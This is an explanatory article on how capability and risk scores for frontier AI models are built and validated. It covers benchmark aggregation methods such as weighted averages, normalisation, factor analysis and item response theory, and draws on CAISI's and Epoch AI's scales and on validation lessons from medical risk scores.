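# How to validate capability and risk scores for frontier AI models as models and benchmarks change

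## What does it mean to validate a score for an AI model?

A capability score for an AI model is a single number that condenses the model's results on many tests. Evaluators build a risk score in much the same way, but to indicate how much harm the model could do or help someone else do. Developers, government institutes and independent research groups publish these scores for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Other people rely on them to choose a product, decide on safeguards, or estimate how far one country's industry trails another's. Validating a score means gathering evidence on whether it supports the use someone wants to make of it. The methods come mostly from educational and psychological testing and from medical statistics, where the same problem arose long before it did in AI.

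Suppose a public agency is thinking of buying a service that runs on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters) from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested the model in April and scored it at 800, plus or minus 28 (CAISI, 2026). On the same scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, but DeepSeek's own results put it level with models about two months old.

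Both sets of results may be accurate. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's figure on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The gap appeared on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including a software engineering test that CAISI keeps private. CAISI also deserves credit for committing to its list of tests in advance, so it did not pick them by their results. But to decide what to do, the agency also needs to know whether a score of 800 predicts how well the model would handle its paperwork, and whether the score would be similar with a different prompt or on next year's tests. A regulator who wanted to attach legal duties to every model above 1000 would need better answers to the same questions.

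### The terms

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for marking them. A summary score, or index, is one number that combines a model's results on several evaluations. A configuration is one model run with a particular reasoning effort, set of tools, scaffold and token budget. The scaffold is the software around the model that lets it work through a task in steps, and the token budget limits how much text the model may process. A model family is a group of models that share a developer, base model or training lineage, and therefore tend to make similar errors. The construct is the property the score is supposed to measure, such as general capability or the ability to assist a cyberattack.

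The 800 is DeepSeek V4 Pro's summary score over nine benchmarks in five domains, at its maximum reasoning setting. The construct it is meant to measure is what CAISI calls aggregate capability, and it is fair to ask whether such a thing exists. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) uses a thermometer to explain the difference between scoring and measuring. The height of the mercury is a score, and people accept it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how heat makes mercury expand. AI evaluators often have a score without a comparable understanding of what produces it.

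### What a single result depends on

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, gives an equation for one benchmark result. In slightly shortened notation it reads:

$$Y = h_{b,v}(p, r, j;\; \theta_{m,t}) + \varepsilon$$

In words, the observed result equals the underlying ability, as one version of one benchmark measures it under particular test conditions, plus error. Here *Y* is the observed result, *m* the model, *b* the benchmark and *v* its version, *p* the prompt or scaffold, *r* the compute budget, *j* the judge or grader, and *t* the date. The ability θ may be several abilities. The function *h* turns ability into a result, and ε is the remaining error. Costa offers the equation as a way to keep track of what affects a result and does not estimate it from data. It is still useful because it shows that θ, which nobody observes, is the only term on the right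 that is a property of the model.

The other terms matter in practice. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese open-weight model, reports that scores on the mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower without a prompt the developer supplied. The testers ran a compressed version of the model on their own servers and warned that the developer's online service might give different results, especially on tests of safeguards. Costa cites work in which the same answers received different scores when researchers changed the AI model used as the grader.

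In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the capabilities of three American models with the developers' system-level safeguards switched off, to see the most the models could do. This is a sensible choice for someone worried about misuse, but it matters to buyers because the resulting capability scores describe configurations that the public cannot use.

"DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800" is therefore shorthand for the score of a particular configuration on particular benchmark versions, with a particular grader, in a particular month. To compare two models fairly, an evaluator has to keep the other terms the same, which is why CAISI controls scaffolds and token budgets. But Costa notes that scores at one fixed budget can understate what a system can do, and that a different budget can change how the systems rank.

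### Reliability, validity and generalisation

Before researchers can validate a score, they have to write down what they want to infer from it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes this the first step of validation, and researchers often need several attempts to state the inference precisely. For example, "this model is about as capable as GPT-5" and "this model will process our forms correctly" are different inferences from the same score of 800, and they need different evidence.

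A score is reliable if running the same configuration on the same test again would produce the same number. An unreliable score is of little use. Even a reliable score may mislead, because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark can return the same score every time while missing a large part of what it was meant to cover.

A score has construct validity if it measures the property its makers intended it to measure. Theorists disagree about what this requires. In the tradition of the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Samuel Messick, validity is a matter of degree and grows as supporting evidence accumulates. Truong and Koyejo side with the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, who holds that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in results. On Borsboom's view, if general capability doesn't exist, no amount of evidence can make an index of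 it valid. Evaluators have to rely on evidence under either view, so the two camps would probably run many of the same studies. One advantage of Borsboom's definition is that evaluators can't take the attribute's existence for granted.

Some empirical evidence supports that caution. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applied the usual statistical methods for extracting capabilities from benchmark results and found that the extracted capabilities are often a proxy for model size, which a developer can look up.

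The standard check on construct validity is whether tests of the same thing agree (convergent evidence) and tests of different things diverge (discriminant evidence). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this check on an unusually large scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, labelled each benchmark with the concept its developers said it measured, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They set aside eight benchmarks with saturation or formatting problems, leaving 48.

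These results suggest that a benchmark's label is an unreliable guide to what it measures. Reasoning tests and knowledge tests ranked the models about as similarly as two reasoning tests did, which suggests that the two labels do not mark separate abilities. Pairs of safety benchmarks that shared a label, such as refusal or bias, often had correlations that were close to zero or negative. In one analysis, a shared answer format predicted the similarity of two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

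Desai and colleagues also looked at BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. A typical item describes two people who go to the gym and asks which of them is strong, and the right answer is that the text gives no way to know. A biased model will get this wrong, and so will a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ is often the only bias result that developers report for recent commercial releases.

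Desai and colleagues do not conclude from these findings that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because "bias" may cover several properties that need not correlate, and because they did not control for the general ability that raises a model's scores on nearly every benchmark. Still, if four tests of "bias" disagree about which models are biased, their average has no clear meaning. An evaluator who wants to combine such tests into a risk score needs to address that disagreement before weighting them.

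A score has criterion validity if it tracks an outcome outside the test, called the criterion. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) singles out the predictive form, in which the criterion is how the model later performs in deployment. The purchasing agency cares most about this form. A score can have criterion validity but lack construct validity. For example, an index that actually measured model size might still predict usefulness in an office quite well, which would largely satisfy the agency. It would be a bigger problem for the regulator, because the index would miss a small model trained specifically for cyberattacks.

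Generalisation concerns whether any of these findings carry over to models and tests the evaluator has not yet seen. This nearly always matters for frontier AI, because the buyer is considering a newer model by the time a study is published.

### How often benchmark authors check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how benchmark authors handle these issues. The review started with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 in the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, an AI model screened them down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445, each of which introduced or substantially changed a benchmark.

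Of the 445 articles, 53.4% offered evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The first figure makes the field look somewhat better than it is, because the reviewers accepted weak evidence. For example, they counted articles that only suggested their design captured what users want better than earlier designs had. More demanding checks were rarer, with 35.2% comparing the benchmark with others on a similar subject and 31.2% comparing it with a more realistic setting. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts such as harmlessness.

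One reviewer coded most of the articles in the review alone, and agreement on the 46 that two people coded was moderate (a kappa, or chance-corrected agreement, of 0.52). The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it stops in 2024. It also covers single benchmarks rather than summary scores. But a summary score is calculated entirely from benchmark results, so if five in six benchmark articles give no measure of uncertainty, whoever combines the results has to estimate it.

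### Lessons from medical risk scores

Medical researchers have built and tested summary scores for decades. These scores typically combine a patient's age, blood pressure and other measurements into a probability, such as the probability of dying within a month. Medical statisticians judge them by two properties, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a score ranks patients (or AI models), or separates cases with an outcome from cases without it. Calibration is how closely the probabilities implied by a score match the observed frequencies.

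A score's calibration can worsen while its discrimination holds steady. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, its discrimination showed no systematic decline, but its calibration became much worse. At the start it predicted an average risk of 5.6% when 4.1% of patients died, and by the end it predicted 7.6% when only 2.8% died. A surgeon could still have used it to judge which of two patients was at greater risk, but not to estimate either patient's risk of death. Researchers often don't check calibration. In the review *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, 82% of the articles that tested a score on new patients reported discrimination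 and 18% assessed calibration.

Medical statisticians also insist on separating development from validation, and AI evaluators should do the same. Developers use the development set to choose and fit a score. They keep the validation set out of that fitting and use it only to test the finished score. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, show why. They took records of 20,207 trauma patients and fitted models to predict death within 28 days from 14 variables, ten of which were pure noise. They measured discrimination with the c statistic, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A model fitted to all the patients reached 0.815. When they fitted models to small samples and tested each one on its own sample, the c statistic ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was on average much too high, because the models had fitted chance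 patterns in the samples, including patterns in the noise variables.

It is easy to make the same mistake with a summary score for AI models. Someone who chooses the benchmarks and their weights while looking at a few dozen models has many chances to arrive at a formula that suits those particular models. And an average of ten benchmarks will correlate with each of them largely because it includes them, so a high correlation is very weak evidence that the score is valid.

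Even a score on a held-out portion of the same data can mislead. Van Calster and colleagues describe a system that detected hip fractures in X-ray images with a c statistic of 0.78 on images that its developers had set aside at random. The figure fell to 0.52 once the researchers matched fracture and non-fracture cases on patient details and on hospital details such as the type of scanner. Medical prediction models therefore also need external validation, on data from another time or place. Across 104 models of cardiovascular disease, the median c statistic was 0.76 on development data and 0.64 on new patients, though about a third of the fall arose because the new patients were more similar to one another. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that researchers can check a prediction model in particular settings at particular times but can never validate it permanently.

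The comparison with AI fails because AI models are few and related to one another. A common rule of thumb in medicine is that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group to be informative, whereas CAISI fitted its scale to 35 models in total. Many of those are successive releases from the same few companies, so they carry less information than 35 unrelated patients. Adding questions doesn't solve this problem, since ten thousand questions can measure precisely how these models perform and still provide little evidence about a new developer's model.

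The other difference is that both the models and the tests keep changing. Medical scores drift too, as EuroSCORE did, but over years. Benchmarks can also saturate, which means that models all score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Blood pressure readings do not have this problem, but Desai and colleagues had to discard four of their 56 benchmarks because of it. Developers also work to raise their results on popular benchmarks, which Bean and colleagues liken to overfitting by repeated use of the same validation data. Medicine has a partial counterpart, since doctors who act on a high risk estimate may prevent the death it predicted, but patients do not train for a blood test as developers train models for benchmarks. A validation study of an AI score covers only the models and benchmark versions it tested, and somebody has to repeat it when those change.

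## How are many evaluation results combined into one score?

An evaluator who has tested a group of models has a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The table usually has gaps, because few models are tested on every benchmark. Turning each row into one number requires deciding how much each benchmark counts and what to do about the gaps. With simple methods, the evaluator makes these choices openly, while more elaborate methods leave some of them to a statistical procedure, where they are harder to see.

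### Weighted averages

The simplest summary score is a weighted average:

$$S_m = \sum_b w_b\, x_{mb}, \qquad \sum_b w_b = 1$$

Here $x_{mb}$ is model *m*'s result on benchmark *b*, and $w_b$ is that benchmark's weight. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, calculates its Intelligence Index this way. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index (November 2026) has nine evaluations in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category counts for 25% of the index, and individual evaluations count for 5% to 15%.

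An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. In a snapshot published by the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka, Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category, for a total of 26.0. A model that scored 26 in every category would get the same total. Someone choosing an all-purpose office assistant may not mind this. It is a bigger problem in a risk score, because a model that can help with one kind of attack is just as dangerous if it can't help with the others.

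The weights should depend on what the score is for. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes for different professions, built largely from the same evaluations. AutomationBench-AA, a test of routine work in business software, counts for 35% of the index for strategy and operations and 5% of the legal one. A 20-point improvement on this test therefore adds 7 points to the first index and 1 point to the second. The company bases these weights on how often each capability comes up in real tasks in the field. Weights in a general index are harder to justify because no particular job determines them.

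The way a result is rescaled can also change how much it counts toward the index. One of the nine evaluations, AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A lead of 200 Elo points therefore becomes 0.1, which at a weight of 15% adds 1.5 points to the index. A model would need to answer another 15% of the questions correctly on HLE-Diamond, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, to gain as much. Dividing by 1000 instead would have doubled Briefcase's influence without changing its official weight.

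A benchmark on which all models score about the same has little effect on their ranking, whatever its weight. In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the four models scored between 93% and 96% on one mathematics competition and between 32% and 71% on a set of hacking challenges. With equal weights, the hacking challenges would affect the ranking far more.

### Min-max normalisation

One way to even out these differences is to stretch every benchmark to the same range. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) does this by min-max normalisation:

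$$s_{mb} = \frac{x_{mb} - \min_b}{\max_b - \min_b}$$

The worst model tested on a benchmark gets 0, the best gets 1, and the others fall in between. The lab then averages these scores, giving half the weight to general benchmarks and half to benchmarks for the relevant risk area. For cyber offence it used four security benchmarks, so each counts for 12.5% of the combined score. Each general benchmark counts for less than 5%.

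However, the minimum and maximum depend on which models the lab tested. Adding a new best or worst model changes every other model's normalised result on that benchmark, except for any model still at the opposite end of the range. In the lab's results on USACO, a set of programming competition problems, OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest at 62.9, DeepSeek-R1 came second at 47.9, and the lowest score was 3.3. DeepSeek-R1's normalised result is therefore 0.75, but it would have been 1 if the lab had left out o4-mini.

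Adding a model to the table can even reverse the order of two others. The lab used USACO and GAIA, a test of everyday assistant tasks, to measure agentic ability, the ability to carry out tasks in many steps with tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on USACO and Claude 4 Sonnet did better on GAIA. Without o4-mini in the table, Gemini has the higher average of these two normalised results, at 0.749 to Claude's 0.707. With o4-mini included, Claude is very slightly ahead, at 0.629 to 0.626, although both models' answers are the same. This happens because o4-mini's high score widens the range on USACO by a third, which makes Gemini's advantage there count for less.

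A fixed range, such as the one Artificial Analysis uses for Briefcase, avoids this problem. But models eventually reach the end of the range, and the evaluator then has to change it.

### Principal components and factor analysis

An evaluator can also let the data determine the weights. Principal component analysis begins by standardising each benchmark: it subtracts the average result and divides by the standard deviation, to give $z_{mb}$. It then looks for the weights that spread the models out as far as possible:

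$$\max_{w}\; \mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_b w_b\, z_{mb}\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_b w_b^2 = 1$$

The first principal component is the weighted sum of benchmark results that captures the most variation across models, and it can serve as a summary score. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Benchmarks that rise and fall together get large weights, so an evaluator who includes six mathematics tests and one hacking test will usually get a score that mostly reflects mathematics, even if they never decided that mathematics matters most.

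Factor analysis looks similar but makes a claim about where the results come from. With a single factor, the equation is:

$$z_{mb} = \lambda_b f_m + \varepsilon_{mb}$$

The factor $f_m$ is model *m*'s ability, the loading $\lambda_b$ measures how strongly benchmark *b* depends on that ability, and $\varepsilon_{mb}$ covers everything specific to that benchmark. If the errors are independent, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. If the observed correlation is much higher, the two benchmarks have something else in common, such as the shared answer formats that Desai and colleagues found. This makes factor analysis easier to check than principal components, because even a table of random numbers has a first principal component.

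In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers specify in advance which benchmarks should depend on which factors, then test how well that structure fits the data. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) applied this method to more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They combined it with generalizability theory, which splits the variation in scores by source, to find out how much of a ranking reflects real differences between models. A good statistical fit doesn't establish what a factor represents. Kearns's finding that extracted capabilities often track model size is a reason not to call a factor "general capability" merely because it was extracted first.

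Standard versions of both methods need a complete table. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook advises that tables with many gaps require either a model that explicitly handles missing results or a way to fill them in that accounts for why they are missing. Accounting for why results are missing is difficult because developers often choose which ones to publish.

### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where students often sit different versions of an exam. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the items together. In the one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model or 1PL, the probability that model *i* solves task *j* is:

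$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the ability of the model and $\delta_j$ is the difficulty of the task. When they are equal, the probability of success is 50%. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 75% probability means odds of 3 to 1. The odds are $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$. On any task, the ratio of two models' odds is $e^{\theta_1 - \theta_2}$, because the task's difficulty cancels out.

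This helps when models have taken different tests. Suppose, for example, that all tasks within a test are equally hard, that each additional 200 points on the ability scale triples the odds of success, and that model B has an ability of 600.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Average of tests taken | 1PL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | not taken | 75% | 400 |
| B | 90% | 50% | 70% | 600 |
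| C | not taken | 75% | 75% | 800 |

The average puts B last, although B beat A on the only test they both took. It also gives A the same score as C, which took a much harder test. IRT uses B's results to compare the tests. B's odds are 9 to 1 on the easy test and 1 to 1 on the hard one, so the hard test cuts the odds by a factor of nine. A's odds on the easy test are a third of B's, and C's odds on the hard test are three times B's, which gives the scores in the last column. The formula also predicts that A would score 25% on the hard test and C about 96% on the easy one.

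The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. If B had scored 25% on the hard test, perhaps because its developer had neglected the subject, the test would seem harder and C's score would rise from 800 to 1000 with no change in C's own results. IRT needs many models and tests that overlap so that no single model has this much influence.

When every AI model has a result on every task, the one-parameter (1PL) model ranks them in the same order as a simple count of tasks solved. Two AI models with the same number of correct answers get the same ability estimate, even if one of them solved harder tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* calls this property the sufficiency of sum scores and treats it as one reason for 1PL's special status in measurement theory. Unlike a simple average, 1PL provides a scale based on odds and a way to handle missing results.

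The two-parameter version, or 2PL, gives each task a slope $a_j$ as well as a difficulty, for which the usual letter is now $b_j$:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

A task with a steep slope separates strong models from weak ones sharply, and solving it counts for more. Giving each task its own slope is more realistic than treating all tasks alike, but it requires estimating twice as many numbers about the tasks. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn that AI benchmark data often looks quite unlike the human test data for which statisticians designed the standard estimation methods.

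*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) compares IRT with averaging in simulations where the true order of the systems is known. In one simulation, eight invented security products faced six kinds of attack, and a third of the results were missing. A poor product faced only easy attacks, while the best faced mostly hard ones. The ranking by averages had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, and the 2PL ranking matched it perfectly. In another simulation with no missing results, both methods recovered the true order.

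Kang generated the data with the 2PL formula, so IRT was almost certain to do well. The simulations show how far averages can go wrong, but they provide little evidence of how well IRT handles real models, whose abilities may not follow the formula. Kang also notes that the estimates can be biased if results are missing for reasons the formula does not cover. An evaluator with enough money can avoid missing results by running every test on every model. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) did so to get a complete table, and fitted IRT to both safety and capability benchmarks.

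### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method:

$$\mathrm{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. The researchers used average benchmark scores because results on single tasks are often unavailable. Their data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contained only 1,324 scores, so about four out of five model-benchmark pairs had no score. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

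The fitting procedure finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the scores in the table. A benchmark gets a high difficulty if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it, and a steep slope if its scores climb quickly from weaker to stronger models. Ho and colleagues used least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, uses a Bayesian fit that also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives a range of plausible values for each model.

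Epoch AI illustrates the effect of slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from an expected score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. The same ECI lead therefore changes the odds by different amounts on different benchmarks. A 10-point lead multiplies them by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

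The formula alone can't fix the scale. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch therefore assigns values to two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places the rest in relation to them:

$$\mathrm{ECI}_m = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C_m - C_{\text{Claude 3.5 Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Claude 3.5 Sonnet}}}$$

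A model that scores 160 is above GPT-5 by half the distance between the two anchors. The anchors have no margin of error because their scores are set by definition, which doesn't mean that anyone knows their capabilities exactly.

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It added older benchmarks to extend the range of difficulty. It excludes benchmarks that use Elo ratings because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where they are most informative. Some scores come from developers, who may publish only the favorable ones. Epoch tries to reduce this bias by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

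Test conditions are less uniform for the ECI than in CAISI's work. Ho and colleagues say that the scores from outside sources were generally not produced with the same scaffold, and that they used the highest score when a model had results under different settings. An ECI value can therefore mix several configurations of a model.

Epoch AI does not assign weights to benchmarks, but some still influence the index more than others. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, and they suspect that their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Benchmarks with steep slopes and little noise also have more influence. A benchmark that measures something unrelated to the others will tend to look noisy or get a shallow slope, so it will count for less. This makes sense if there is one general capability and the aim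 is to measure it, but Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get low scores.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe what models can do. They cite Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who ran a principal component analysis on nearly the same data and found that two components explained most of the variation. The first was roughly what the ECI measures. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a pattern common in Anthropic's Claude models. The ECI omits this second component, which would probably matter to a company buying a coding assistant.

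### The CAISI scale

CAISI fits the one-parameter model to individual tasks, and says it chose this version for its simplicity and strong predictive performance. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI weighted these five domains equally, and weighted benchmarks equally within each domain. Without such weights, a benchmark with 500 tasks would count for far more than one with 30.

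Weighting domains equally gives more weight to each benchmark in a domain that has few of them. Among the nine benchmarks in the published table, ARC-AGI-2 is the only one for abstract reasoning, and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges, is the only one for cyber. Each carries 20%, while each of the three mathematics competitions carries less than 7%. The full fit used 16 benchmarks, so the exact shares may differ. CAISI also ran DeepSeek on only a subset of the hacking challenges and used IRT to estimate its results on the rest.

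CAISI also fixes the token budget for each task. The budget is 1 million weighted tokens on CTF-Archive-Diamond and on PortBench, CAISI's private software engineering test, and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public one. CAISI counts output tokens at full weight, unique input tokens at 23% and total input tokens at 2%.

Because CAISI uses 1PL, its scale should largely agree with a weighted average when no results are missing. As expected, averaging the published results with equal weight for each domain gives about 83% for GPT-5.5, 71% for Opus 4.6 and 63% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same order as their CAISI scores of 1260, 999 and 800.

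The fourth model in the table, GPT-5.4 mini, shows how IRT handles a missing result. It has no score on ARC-AGI-2 because CAISI had technical problems with the run. Over the other four domains it averages 65%, below DeepSeek's 67%, and CAISI's scale also places it below DeepSeek, at 749. A simple average of each model's available results would reverse that order, because only DeepSeek's average would include ARC-AGI-2, one of its worst tests.

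### What a gap of 460 points means

GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than DeepSeek V4 Pro. If 200 points triple the odds, the implied ratio of the odds on any given task is:

$$3^{460/200} = 3^{2.3} \approx 12.5$$

In its later assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI describes the scale as 400 points for a tenfold change in odds. On that scale, a 200-point gap multiplies the odds by 3.16, and GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. The difference is due to rounding. On a task that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

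The published benchmark results look quite different. The last column below is GPT-5.5's odds of success divided by DeepSeek's, calculated from the percentages in CAISI's table.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% | 5.2 |
| PortBench | 78% | 44% | 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
| SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% | 4.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% | 2.7 |
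| SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% | 1.5 |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 1.3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 1.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 97% | undefined |

None of the ratios that can be calculated comes near 12.5. The largest, 5.2, corresponds to a gap of only about 300 points. Rounding can't explain why all the ratios are so low, though it does make some of the figures imprecise. A score of 99% could be anything from 98.5% to 99.5% before rounding, which means odds from 66 to 199. Odds also apply only loosely to PortBench, because it gives partial credit.

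Averaging over tasks of mixed difficulty can explain much of it. For example, a benchmark might have equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and two models' odds of success might differ by a factor of 12.5 on every task. If the weaker model solves 80% of the easy tasks and 2% of the hard ones, it scores 41% overall. The stronger model then solves 98% and 20%, and scores 59%. The odds ratio calculated from the overall scores is only 2.1, because both models solve most of the easy tasks and fail most of the hard ones.

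The 12.5 therefore applies to single tasks, not to benchmark percentages. The ECI works with benchmark averages from the start, so it accounts for the same effect by giving a shallower slope to benchmarks with a wide mix of difficulties.

However, task difficulty would have to vary widely to explain the lowest ratios. With a task-level ratio of 12.5, the stronger model can lead by up to 56 percentage points on a task of middling difficulty, but its lead on FrontierScience was 5 points. For the lead to be that small, nearly every task would have to be so easy that both models solve it or so hard that both fail. Chance may partly explain the small lead, since CAISI later gave standard errors of about 3 points for the two models' results on that test.

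The other possibility is that a single ability doesn't describe these models well. The odds ratios are highest in hacking, private software engineering tasks and abstract reasoning, and mostly lower in science and mathematics. This unevenness alone doesn't prove that there is more than one ability, because benchmarks differ in how much their tasks vary in difficulty, and more variation pulls the odds ratio closer to 1. Variation can't push the ratio past 1, though, so under the one-parameter model the abler system should score higher on every benchmark, apart from chance. A benchmark where it scored lower by more than chance would explain would be stronger evidence of more than one ability.

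Opus 4.6 scored 199 points more than DeepSeek overall, which implies roughly three times the odds of success on any task. Yet DeepSeek did better on FrontierScience (74% to 72%), OTIS-AIME (97% to 92%), SMT (96% to 94%) and PUMaC (96% to 95%). These small differences might be luck, especially on the three mathematics tests, which have only 30 to 58 problems each. But Opus led by 14 to 17 percentage points on the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, so it seems more likely that the two models have different strengths. DeepSeek's training may also have prepared it unusually well for familiar public tests, since PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, where it trailed, are not public. In that case, the second dimension would reflect exposure to the tests more than ability.

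CAISI now fits a separate scale for cyber capability, and Epoch AI publishes a cyber version of the ECI. On CAISI's scales, GLM-5.2's overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but its cyber capability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released two months later. The cyber comparison is more useful to an official concerned about cyberattacks, because the overall score would have made the model look slightly further behind in cyber capability than it was.

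## Which results should be held back to test a score?

An evaluator can hold back test items, whole benchmarks or models to validate a score. The choice depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make.

| Held back | A success supports the claim that | It leaves open whether |
|---|---|---|
| Random items from each benchmark | other questions of the same kind would give about the same score | the score predicts any other benchmark |
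| Whole benchmarks | the score predicts another test in a field it already covers | it predicts tests in a new field |
| Whole domains, such as cyber | the score captures something the domains share | it works for new models |
| Models picked at random | the score works for close relatives of the models in the fit | it works for unrelated models |
| Model families or laboratories | the score works for a developer it has not covered | it works for the next generation |
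| Everything released after a cutoff date | the score would have worked for someone using it on that date | it will keep working |

The order runs only roughly from weakest to strongest, because these tests check two different things. Holding back items, benchmarks or domains tests whether the score works for new questions, while holding back models or families tests whether it works for new models. A score can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Someone considering a new model for a new kind of work needs to check the score against held-back models' results on held-back benchmarks.

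### Items, benchmarks and domains

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, studied micro-benchmarks, the small subsets of a benchmark that researchers run to save money. They split each benchmark in half, selected items from one half and kept the other for testing. They also randomly divided several hundred models into one group used to select the items and another used to test the selection. For each subset, they calculated how far apart two models' accuracies on the full benchmark had to be for the subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time.

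With ten items, no selection method could reliably order models less than 3.5 percentage points apart on MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 questions on academic subjects. With around 250 items, the methods could reliably order models as little as about 2 points apart, and picking items at random worked about as well as the specialised methods. These results barely changed on the held-out half when the researchers selected items from a whole benchmark, but got slightly worse when they selected items subject by subject.

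So the subsets did not just happen to suit particular questions. But the held-out half had the same authors, format and subjects, so it could not have revealed a flaw that all the items share. For example, if BBQ measures reasoning more than bias, testing on a random half of it would not show that.

Yauney and colleagues also show that a high rank correlation can mislead, because most pairs of models in a large collection have very different scores and are easy to order. Among 32 models of similar size, 51% of the pairs were within 5 points on MMLU-Pro, and subsets of 25 items could not reliably order those pairs. Frontier models often have similar scores too, so a validation study should report how often the score orders close pairs correctly.

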